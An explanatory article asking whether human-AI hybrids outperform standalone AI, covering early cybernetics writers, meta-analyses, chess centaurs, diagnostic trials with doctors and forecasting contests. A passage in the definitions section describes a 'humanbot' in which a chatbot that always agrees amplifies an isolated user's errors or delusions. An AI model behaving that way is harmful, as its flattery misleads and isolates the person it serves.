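# Could human-AI hybrids become the most intelligent agents, and would that be safer?

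## What is a human-AI hybrid?

A human-AI hybrid is a person or group of people coupled to artificial intelligence (AI) so closely that they plan and act as one system. The link may be a screen, an organisation's routines or a brain implant. Standalone AI, by contrast, pursues a task without any human taking part in its thinking or decisions. The idea of human-AI hybrids is about as old as AI research, and its founding texts date from the 1950s and 1960s.

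People are interested in hybrids today mostly because machines may come to outperform humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some people expect that even then the most capable agents will be humans combined with AI, and they hope a world led by such humans would be safer than one led by machines. Others think hybrids will be the most capable agents only for a while, or never.

In a human-AI hybrid, the person takes part in the work beyond giving the AI system a goal. If making a request were enough, almost all AI systems would count as hybrids, leaving little standalone AI to compare them with. For example, a manager who types one instruction on Monday and collects the result on Friday has used standalone AI. She would be part of a hybrid if she read the interim results on Tuesday, dropped one line of inquiry and redirected the rest.

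Plain tools are the borderline case at the other end. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, point out that a calculator does the multiplication for people without improving their mathematical ability. They propose "intellectual augmentation" as a broad term that covers both devices that change a person's own mental functioning and devices that only improve the person's decisions. This distinction matters less for hybrids, because the question is what the human and AI can do together, whether or not the human has changed.

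### Forms, from loose to close coupling

| Form | Who sets the goals | Who does the thinking | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person using a chatbot | The person | Both, in turns | The person |
| A person directing many AI agents | The person, who leaves the sub-goals to the agents | Mostly the agents; the person reviews and chooses | The agents, within limits the person sets |
| An organisation run by people and AI | Owners, boards and managers, perhaps on AI advice | Staff and AI systems, each on their own tasks | Both |
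| A person with a brain-computer interface | The person, so far as anyone can separate the two | Brain and machine together | The machine, on signals from the brain, or the person's own body |

A person and a chatbot are coupled through typed messages. The person asks questions, reads and challenges the answers, and eventually uses the result. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) classifies this use of language models as a "co-operative" hybrid. Both partners are complex, a modest amount of information flows between them, and the partnership lasts only as long as their goals and behaviour remain compatible.

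An AI agent, as meant in the table's next row, is a program that carries out a multi-step task and uses other software along the way. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design scheme for AI in virtual and augmented reality, gives the example of a shift manager in air traffic control. The AI drafts a queue of routings and sends conflicting cases back for manual handling, and the manager can reverse any clearance before it goes out. The manager contributes by approving or vetoing the AI's work, and can do this only for as many agents as one person can actually supervise. A manager who approves everything without reading it is back to using standalone AI.

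Organisations are a harder case, because they already outperform individuals without any AI. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys experiments in which groups beat individuals at logic problems, mazes and estimating weights. Adding members did not always help. In a 1952 study of "twenty questions" puzzles, groups of four did no better than pairs, and a 2010 study found that a group's performance depended more on how well its members coordinated than on how intelligent they were. AI members may behave differently from people, but these results are a reason not to assume that a firm becomes more intelligent with every AI system it adds.

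A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Some BCIs use surgically implanted electrodes, while others record brain activity less precisely from outside the skull. Throughput is the rate at which information passes between person and machine, measured in bits per second. An implant does not by itself produce a hybrid intelligence. For example, a paralysed patient who moves a cursor by thought can use a computer again, but the machine may contribute nothing to the patient's reasoning.

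Conversely, very close coupling may need no implant. Solé and colleagues call a hybrid "integrated" when perception, control and decision-making are spread across its biological and artificial parts, and they include tightly coupled pairs of a person and a language model. They then divide integrated hybrids by how much control the person keeps. In a regulated hybrid, the person can still monitor and constrain the whole. In a dysregulated one, which they call the "humanbot", that control has weakened, for instance because an isolated user has grown attached to a chatbot that always agrees, and the loop amplifies errors or delusions instead of correcting them. The scheme is qualitative, and one of its three axes is human feedback control in the text but human cognitive complexity in the diagram's caption. The distinction between closeness and control is still useful, because one can increase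 while the other decreases.

Drugs and genetic changes might also raise human intelligence, but they do not create hybrids because they do not combine a person with a machine. Scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software would not create a hybrid either. The copy might remember a human life, but no living person would take part in its decisions, so it should be counted as a machine when comparing hybrids with machines.

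### Four early accounts

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) starts from the fact that nobody scores above 200 on IQ tests. Ashby argued that searching for greater geniuses was therefore as misguided as it would have been for the Romans to breed stronger slaves for heavy engineering. The steam engine solved the Romans' problem, because a stoker's small effort releases the much larger energy of the coal. A modern workman commands about ten thousand times the power of his own muscles, and an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million.

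To make the analogy work, Ashby treated intelligence as appropriate selection. Producing possible answers is easy (random noise will do it), but picking the right one is hard. Selection can be measured in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Someone who knows two plumbers and decides to call Green makes a one-bit selection. A secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits, so the small selection has led to a much larger one. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, from the same year, applies the arithmetic to a thermostat. Correcting the temperature of a water bath by hand 100 times a day takes 36,500 one-bit decisions a year. If building a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the builder has amplified his effort about 36 times. The additional selection comes from the environment and from whoever made the parts,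 just as a crane driver's additional strength comes from fuel.

Ashby's most ambitious example was a machine for economic policy. People would specify the result they wanted, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and a minimum family income. The machine would then reject arrangements of society until it found one that met those conditions, without consulting its designer again. By the definitions above, such a machine is standalone AI. "Intelligence amplification" has since come to mean using tools to raise human problem-solving ability rather than building a separate mind.

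In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set goals, frame hypotheses, judge results and handle rare, unforeseen cases, while computers did the routine work between decisions. A record he kept of his own working hours in 1957 suggested this division of labour, though he admitted that it covered only one person. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's data into comparable form. One comparison of six experiments took hours of calculation and then a few seconds of judgement. He distinguished this partnership both from machines that merely extend a human operator and from automated systems in which humans do only the tasks that engineers failed to automate.

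Licklider expected the arrangement to be temporary. He conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone" but predicted a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had guessed that it would be 1980 before machines could do much military problem-solving on their own. From this he estimated that there would be five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. He expected humans alone to set the goals "at least in the early years".

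Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force's research office, took a wider view of what the system is. Its unit of study was a human together with language, artifacts and methods, plus the training to use them. Most mental work, on this account, is already composite. Even writing a long memo mixes steps in the head with steps on paper, and a further "executive" skill decides which step comes next. Engelbart imagined a typewriter that could copy and rearrange passages from old drafts, and reasoned that it would do more than save typing. Writers could put down thoughts in any order, keep more complicated material in play, and in time reorganise how they worked. Two things follow for any test of hybrids. The "unaided" human in such a test is someone whom schooling and writing have already augmented. And a study that gives people a new tool for an afternoon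 measures a hybrid that lacks most of its training. (Philosophers later went further with the "extended mind" thesis, on which such tools can be literal parts of a mind.)

Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) connected this tradition to forecasts of superhuman intelligence. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, said he would be surprised if such intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might arrive: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might do so together with their users, interfaces might become so intimate that their users counted as superhuman, or biology might improve the brain. He grouped the network and interface routes as Intelligence Amplification and thought they were very likely easier than pure AI, since in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He suggested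 letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments. He had hoped to find that this route was also clearly safer, but he did not, partly because he feared it would create a "sinister elite".

### What "most intelligent" can mean

A superintelligence usually means an agent that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all kinds of thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Erler and Müller quote, doesn't specify how such an intellect is built, so a hybrid could qualify. But the claim that hybrids will be the "most intelligent" agents can mean several things.

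Breadth is the range of problems an agent handles well. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, Go and shogi better than any human, has very little breadth. A hospital has more breadth than any of its doctors, but breadth does not guarantee good choices. A reader's comment on the AI Impacts page objects to calling companies superintelligent because they persist for years in mistakes that outsiders can see, and their share price often jumps when they dismiss the executive responsible.

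Speed is another separate matter. Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly" superhuman, and doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at one human insight. Cost determines how much of an agent's intelligence people will use. Finally, the most intelligent agent need not be the most powerful, because achieving goals in the world depends on money, legal standing and allies as well as on thinking.

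In ordinary use, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Solé and colleagues define agency more narrowly, as the degree to which a system's survival depends on its own choices. They write this as |∂J/∂π|, where π is the rule the system follows for choosing actions and J is the distance it can expect to keep from breakdown under that rule, added up over time. An animal scores high because a bad choice can kill it, while a program that its owners can pause, copy and restart scores low however capable it is. A hybrid would score higher than standalone AI almost automatically, because its human part is mortal. The measure is therefore a poor guide to which of them would be better at a task such as designing a drug.

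The fair test of a hybrid's capability is to compare it with the best standalone AI available at the same date and for the same cost. A hybrid that beats last year's AI may do so only because it uses this year's better AI. If a specialist charges $100 an hour and works with an AI system that costs $10 an hour, the comparison should be with the best standalone AI that $110 an hour can buy. That money might pay for longer runs, or for many copies that check one another's work. To pass the test, the specialist has to add more than an extra $100 an hour of computing would.

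A human-AI pair achieves augmentation when it does better than the human alone, and synergy when it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. The two are easily confused. In 1993, Vinge remarked that a PhD holder with a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. This was synergy at the time, because the workstation could not have sat the test by itself. With a better machine, the same partnership can become mere augmentation even if the person gets no worse. A field's cyborg period is the stage when human-AI teams beat both unaided humans and standalone AI. Licklider's interim is the same stage under an older name.

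### What is in dispute

Much of the disagreement about capability is over how long cyborg periods last and whether every field has one. Optimists expect people to keep supplying something machines lack, or expect better interfaces to remove the bottleneck between brain and computer. The best-known version of this optimism is "the merge", a proposal associated with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk that humans should join with AI to avoid being displaced by it. Sceptics expect the human share of the work to shrink until it hinders more than it helps. Competition would then favour standalone AI, even if many people would rather keep a human involved.

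Even if hybrids became the most intelligent agents, they might not be safer than standalone AI. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its makers or users intend or, more broadly, what is good for people. The worry about standalone AI is that it may pursue something else. In a hybrid, a person supplies at least some of the goals. It is unclear whether this would restrain the machine, or whether the machine would change what the person wants or simply give the person far more power to act on existing motives. Some people who doubt that hybrids can stay ahead of standalone AI still think enhanced people might work out how to align it while they can still contribute.

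## Do people with AI outperform AI alone?

In experiments that have compared the two, people with AI do not outperform AI alone on average. Such experiments are fairly rare. Most studies only compare people using AI with people working unaided, so they can show that AI improves people's performance (augmentation), but not that the combination outperforms both the person and the AI working alone (synergy).

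Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. Their search covered January 2020 to June 2023 and found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. Those 74 papers described 106 experiments, which gave 370 comparisons because many experiments had several conditions or measures of success.

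The experiments scored performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every difference to a common unit called Hedges' g. This is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores (the standard deviation), with a correction for small samples. On average, the pairs did worse than whichever partner was better alone, with a g of −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average pair at about the 41st percentile of the stronger partner's solo results. The pairs did a good deal better than the person alone, with an average g of +0.64, which puts the average pair at about the 74th percentile of people's solo results.

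This baseline is strict because it assumes that somebody already knows whether the person or the AI is better at the task, which may not be true in a new field. The average also hides real differences between experiments, since sampling error accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the synergy results.

One such difference is the type of task. In decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, pairs averaged −0.27. In creation tasks, where they produce something open-ended, such as text or an image, pairs averaged +0.19. The gap between the two averages is statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks, based on 34 comparisons, is not. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation suits pairs because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine work to the machine. About 85 per cent of the comparisons involved decisions, so the overall average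 mostly reflects decision tasks.

Which partner was stronger alone mattered more. When people outperformed the AI, the pair did better than people alone, with an average effect of +0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone, with an average effect of −0.54. One team ran the same experiment on several tasks, with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. At identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues guess that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, though they did not test this.

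AI systems are improving much faster than people are. If the pattern holds over time, a partnership that gains from AI today would start to do worse than the AI alone once the AI overtook its human partner. The data can't establish whether the pattern holds over time, since they compare different tasks at roughly the same date.

The experiments also tested a narrow kind of hybrid. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, but the interval (−0.42 to 0.87) is wide enough that the true effect could be a large benefit or a moderate loss. Vaccaro and colleagues also excluded tasks that a person or an AI cannot attempt alone, where a pair might be most useful.

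*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experimenters have underestimated how much synergy is possible because they have neglected what people learn from working with an AI, especially when they find out afterwards which answers were right. This applies Engelbart's point about training to modern experiments. The paper also notes that synergy is well documented when researchers collect independent human and AI judgements and combine them with a statistical formula. People evidently have information that AI lacks, but synergy is harder to achieve when a person has to decide, case by case, whose judgement to use.

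### Experiments with generative AI

The 2024 analysis mostly covered older systems that classify or predict, and none of its experiments could have used a model released after mid-2023. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) return to the question but cover only generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. They use AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the numbers, and the agents repeat the process as new papers appear.

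Their October 2026 analysis covers 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with generative AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 54 of the 451 experiments also measured the AI alone, and in these the human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Removing eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. In 2024 the researchers had considered generative AI promising for synergy in creation tasks, but the new analysis found no synergy across all tasks combined.

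The change from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that hybrids have got worse, because the confidence intervals overlap and the tasks are different. The few experimenters who test the AI alone may also choose tasks they expect it to do well, which would make hybrids look worse than they are. The automated method is another source of error. A second AI system rechecked 30 decisions about which papers to include and agreed with 83 per cent of them, and the researchers' own checks were small.

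Vaccaro and colleagues found more synergy where people and AI divided the labour between them, which fits the suspicion that the adviser-and-judge arrangement is part of the problem. But they made many such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, and experiments that divide labour may differ in other ways too, so the finding still needs to be tested in controlled trials.

### Chess

People have tried hybrids in chess for longer than in almost any other field, and in that time chess programs have gone from roughly matching the best humans to being far stronger.

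In June 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player allowed to consult a computer during the game. Chess players came to call such human-computer teams "centaurs". The match ended 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers a month earlier. In a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books*, Kasparov explained that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The match couldn't show whether either centaur was better than its machine, because no chess program, or engine, played alone in León.

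In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers, including engines playing alone. Kasparov reported that teams of humans and machines beat even the strongest engines, including Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who ran three computers at once. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the computers to look deeply into particular positions, which made up for their weaker chess and hardware. This is the best-known example of synergy, but it was one tournament, and the entrants used whatever equipment they had, so nobody compared a team with its own engine running alone.

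Engines have improved since then, and the best human player would now lose nearly every game against one. When moves have to be quick, a human partner mostly slows the engine down. The remaining debate is about whether a human partner helps in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines because nobody could enforce a ban on people playing from home, but its 2023 rules require players to decide their own moves.

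Jon Edwards, an American who won the world correspondence championship in 2022, believes that he contributed something his engines could not. He told the magazine *New In Chess* that the key was planning, meaning judging where pieces belong, which exchanges to make and in what order. His favourite example is a 119-move game against an opponent named Osipov. To make progress, Edwards had to force Osipov to advance a pawn by one square before 50 moves passed without a capture or pawn move, after which the game could be declared a draw. The manoeuvre took him 38 moves, and he thinks no computer would have found it. People who follow correspondence chess tentatively suggest that humans contribute mostly by preparing openings. A player may direct the engine's effort by looking for lines that seem harmless in a quick engine analysis but turn out badly in a deeper one.

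Sceptics answer that the results don't support this. Edwards did not win the Osipov game. By one critic's count, he won only two games in the final, one because his opponent entered the wrong move and the other because his opponent withdrew, and drew the rest. If almost every game is a draw, perhaps anyone with a fast computer who enters the moves correctly could do as well. A sceptic would also say that if a far stronger player never considers a sequence, such as the 38-move plan, the sequence is probably inferior.

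That last argument is weak, because an engine can be much better than a person overall and still be worse at some part of the game, such as seeing a slow plan that lies beyond the depth of its search. The draws are also weaker evidence than they seem, since elite players often draw against each other even when they aren't equally skilled. Once both sides have a strong engine, chess may leave so little room for improvement that even a real human contribution would rarely change the result. The sceptics still have a point, though, because a contribution that rarely changes the result isn't worth much in practice.

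It would be easy to design a direct test in which Edwards, with his usual equipment, plays a long series of games against a novice running the same engines on the same hardware. The championship can't replace this test because it has no official engine-only entrants, although a player who copied the engine's every move would be hard to detect. So chess offers reasonable evidence of a cyborg period around 2005, but no clear date for its end.

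### Doctors with AI

Medicine has the best controlled trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases adapted from real patients. Half the doctors could use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and half had only conventional resources such as medical reference sites. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the doctors' reasoning as well as their final diagnosis. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone three times, and its median score was 92 per cent.

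The doctors may have gained so little from a tool that was better than they were because they were unfamiliar with it. Of the 50 doctors, 14 had used a language model at most once, whereas the researchers had refined the prompt for the AI's solo runs over several attempts. The doctors may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

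Later trials changed the conditions and found larger benefits. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a version of GPT and tested it with 70 clinicians. It formed its own opinion of each case, then wrote a synthesis comparing that opinion with the doctor's and marking where they disagreed. In Pakistan, Qazi, Ali and colleagues trained the doctors instead. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on the 58 who completed the trial. According to LUMS, the Lahore university where the lead researchers work, every participant had 20 hours of instruction, including practice at recognising the AI's mistakes. In a mainly French trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult cases to 97 participants,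 most of them kidney specialists, and showed 53 of the participants ready-made suggestions from GPT-5.

All four trials measured the AI alone:

| Trial | AI system | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | Custom GPT | 75% | 85% if the AI gave its opinion first, 82% if the doctor did | 90% |
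| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | GPT-4o | 42.6% | 71.4% | 11.5 points above doctors with AI |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The AI alone has the highest score in each row, though the percentages cannot be compared between rows because the cases and scoring differ. The best result for hybrids in the table is in *From Tool to Teammate*, where the difference between the AI alone and the teams of doctors and AI was not statistically significant.

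The kidney trial shows most clearly where the loss occurs. Doctors in the AI group first answered by themselves and then saw GPT-5's suggestion. In 178 cases the doctor was wrong and GPT-5 was right, but the doctor switched to a correct answer in only 85 of them. Of 69 answers that were correct before the doctor saw a wrong suggestion, only one became incorrect. The doctors rejected nearly all of GPT-5's errors, but they also ignored about half of its useful corrections.

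The most encouraging detail comes from the Pakistani trial, where LUMS reports that doctors outperformed the AI in 31 per cent of cases. Qazi says these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed. A team that could recognise those cases in advance, and leave the others to the AI, would do better than either partner alone. But the potential gain is probably smaller than the 31 per cent suggests, because when two partners of similar ability work on the same cases, each will do better on some of them by luck, and nobody can predict which ones.

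*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to test and treat the patients in five written cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. The trial also tested GPT-4 alone, and the model's score did not differ significantly from that of the doctors who used it.

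Some of the most publicised medical results come from studies that didn't test people working with AI. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports on a study in *Science* in which an OpenAI reasoning model made better diagnoses than two experienced physicians using the same records from a Boston hospital's emergency department. This comparison can't show how the physicians would have done with the model's help, so it isn't evidence for augmentation or synergy.

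Reviews of the wider medical literature are consistent with the trials. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with AI did not consistently beat AI alone in studies that measured both. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, found that teams rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, much as Topalov gained more than Kasparov in León.

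Synergy does occur, however. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) reanalyses several medical data sets and finds synergy in one endoscopy task, grading the severity of ulcerative colitis, but not in reading MRI scans, reading heart traces or two other endoscopy tasks. In the four tasks without synergy, the AI was better than the unaided clinicians, and the clinicians did not reliably catch its errors. Synergy depends mainly on whether people can reliably catch the AI's errors.

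All these trials probably overstate the AI's diagnostic ability. Someone had already examined the patient, selected the relevant facts and written them up, which is a large part of diagnosis that a language model can't do by itself. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models, in which the models outperformed people in only a third of direct comparisons. They did so less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Hybrids may therefore compare better with AI alone on a ward than they do on written cases. But testing this would require a ward trial with an AI-alone arm, which would be hard to run safely.

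### Forecasting and mathematics

Forecasting tests broad judgement, and neither people nor machines can have memorised the answers, because the answers are unknown when they make their predictions. Metaculus (2026), a public forecasting platform, reported in February 2026 that its professional forecasters were still better than AI models, but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

The gap closed faster than that in at least some competitions. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, with people third and fourth. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute had reported that AI systems matched "superforecasters", the people with the best records, on its own changing set of questions.

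*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting AI, gives a plausible reason. People use judgement partly in place of analysis they don't have time to do. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from PDF files published by Ethiopia's electoral board. The author still compares the tournaments to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI is as good as the best people.

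These contests also don't settle the question of hybrids, because some of the "human" entrants may have been hybrids themselves. *Tetlock Among the Machines* notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If these entrants did too, the September result is worse for hybrids than the headlines suggested, because standalone systems finished ahead of people who had AI's help. But the reported rankings have no separate category for people using AI, so outsiders can't tell how much help the third- and fourth-placed people had, or whether they used systems as good as the winner's. Measuring synergy would require giving forecasters the winning system and scoring them against that system working alone.

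The winning systems also depend on human skill. Hindustan Times describes how start-ups combine models from different companies and have them debate a question, buy data that ordinary chatbots can't reach, and test their systems on past events to see which instructions work best. The developers take no part in individual forecasts, so the systems still count as standalone AI. People may be needed for this design work for longer than they are needed to forecast alongside AI.

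People probably retain an advantage on less standard questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based on conversations with members of the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI did significantly worse on these conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions when the institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts thought AI was still worse at them than top superforecasters, but would not guess how it compared with an average intelligent person. Conditional forecasts are more useful for making decisions than ordinary ones, so they are a natural place to look for synergy. An advantage for people alone would make synergy likely, but a trial would still have to show that a superforecaster can use AI without picking up its mistakes.

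The well-known achievements of AI in mathematics don't show whether people with AI outperform AI alone, because they either compare AI with unaided people or include no comparison. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The hundreds of students in the contest all worked without AI. Language models have since solved important open problems, which *Tetlock Among the Machines* gives as a reason for taking AI forecasters more seriously. When an AI solves a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve, it has outperformed people working without it, but we can't tell whether a mathematician with the same AI would have solved it sooner or chosen a more interesting problem. When a mathematician and an AI produce a proof together, we don't know what the AI would have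 done alone.

Mathematicians could run the missing comparison by having the same AI attempt a set of unsolved problems with and without an expert, on the same computing budget. Proofs are easier to check than diagnoses, and the test could include choosing problems as well as solving them. The outcome is hard to guess. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which discusses AI in research generally, warns that people and AI may make the same errors because they rely on the same literature and conventional assumptions. An expert who has read the same papers as the AI may therefore add little independent information.

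## When does a weaker human partner still help?

In principle, a hybrid never has to do worse than the AI alone, because the person can accept every answer the AI gives. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) argues that someone who makes the best possible use of two sources of information can't do worse than with one of them, since she can ignore the other.

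But a person who accepts every AI recommendation adds nothing to the decision. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why, legal and ethical reasons aside, anyone would involve her. To contribute, she has to overrule the AI sometimes. Some of those overrides will be mistakes, and checking the AI's recommendations takes time.

### The override condition

Consider a decision that is simply right or wrong. The AI is right with probability a. When the AI is right, the person wrongly overrides it at rate w, and when it is wrong, she rescues the answer at rate r. The team's score is:

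a(1 − w) + (1 − a)r

The first term is the right answers she leaves alone and the second is the wrong answers she corrects. The team beats the AI if this total is greater than a, which happens when (1 − a)r is greater than aw, or:

r/w > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is correct. The odds are 9 to 1 for an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, 99 to 1 at 99 per cent and 999 to 1 at 99.9 per cent, so small gains in the AI's accuracy make the test much harder for the person to pass.

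Suppose the human partner corrects half of the AI's errors (r = 0.5) and spoils 3 per cent of its right answers (w = 0.03). If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the team is right 92.3 per cent of the time, so she helps. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the team is right only 96.5 per cent of the time, so she does harm, though she is as skilled as before. In every thousand cases with the more accurate AI, she rescues 5 answers and spoils about 30. She helps only when the AI's accuracy is below r/(r + w), which here is 94.3 per cent. To help the 99 per cent AI while still correcting half its errors, she would have to spoil fewer than about one in 200 of its right answers.

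These rates are only illustrative, and the formula omits a good deal. It treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If correcting a wrong answer did six times as much good as spoiling a right one did harm, the same reviewer would be barely worth adding to the 99 per cent AI. The formula also ignores delay. With the 90 per cent AI, she adds 23 right answers per thousand cases, and that gain has to justify the time taken by a thousand reviews.

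Few experiments measure that trade-off. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue in *Position* that developers should routinely test AI together with people, which they call centaur evaluation. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a page about the same project, proposes scoring a team's performance as a function of computing and minutes of human time. Testers could then compare the benefit of an extra minute of human time with that of extra computing. The project's own evaluations are still in preparation.

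The condition applies only to the cases the person reviews, so a much weaker partner can still help. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 cases and gets 990 right. It flags 40 cases as uncertain, and 8 of those answers are wrong, so the odds that a flagged answer is right are only 4 to 1. If the reviewer checks only those 40, corrects 4 wrong answers and changes about 1 right answer to a wrong one, the team gets 993 right. This depends on the AI flagging the cases it is likely to get wrong, and its worst errors may be ones it is confident about.

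### The condition in real data

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* gives the counts needed to calculate all three rates from seven medical data sets. Clinicians answered first, then saw the AI's answer, then made a final decision. A "wrong override" here includes cases where a clinician just kept an earlier wrong answer.

| Task | AI right (a) | Wrong overrides (w) | Rescues (r) | r/w | r/w needed | Clinicians alone | Team |
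|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80% | 20% | 66% | 3.3 | 4.1 | 76% | 77% |
| Heart traces | 70% | 17% | 29% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 59% | 66% |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 83% | 16% | 49% | 3.0 | 5.0 | 73% | 78% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 81% | 10% | 39% | 4.0 | 4.2 | 78% | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 80% | 10% | 63% | 6.1 | 4.0 | 83% | 84% |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 11% | 86% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 79% | 88% |
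| Colorectal lesions | 73% | 5% | 42% | 7.6 | 2.7 | 77% | 80% |

The team beats the AI in the last three tasks, which are also the three in which clinicians alone were at least as accurate as the AI. No clearly weaker human partner helped in any of the seven data sets. Five of the data sets used a simulated AI, so they are better evidence about how clinicians respond to advice than about any real product.

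In the four failures, clinicians deferred too little to the AI, perhaps because they had already committed themselves to an answer. In the MRI task, they kept a wrong answer against correct advice 238 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice only 21 times. The other three failures show an imbalance in the same direction. The paper instead describes the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

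A person using a chatbot can also do worse than the chatbot alone because the person has to ask the question. *ChatBench* (2025) compared people using a chatbot with the same chatbot given the full text of each exam question. On questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in all 50 of its solo runs, more than 300 conversations with people still ended in a wrong answer. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36 per cent of those conversations. In the rest it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had asked a related but different question or left out something important. The comparison is a little unfair to people, because the AI working alone received a question somebody had already written, while outside an exam someone has to work out what to ask.

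*ChatBench* also found that people improved on a weaker AI's results more often than on a stronger one's. People using GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone on 57 per cent of questions and better on 15 per cent. With Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model, they did worse than the AI alone on 39 per cent and better on 44 per cent.

### Why different mistakes matter

A weaker partner can correct the AI only if she is sometimes right where it is wrong. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into types and assume that the team's average error on each type falls between the person's and the AI's. Under that assumption, the team can beat both partners only if each is better than the other on some types and the person relies on the AI more where it is better.

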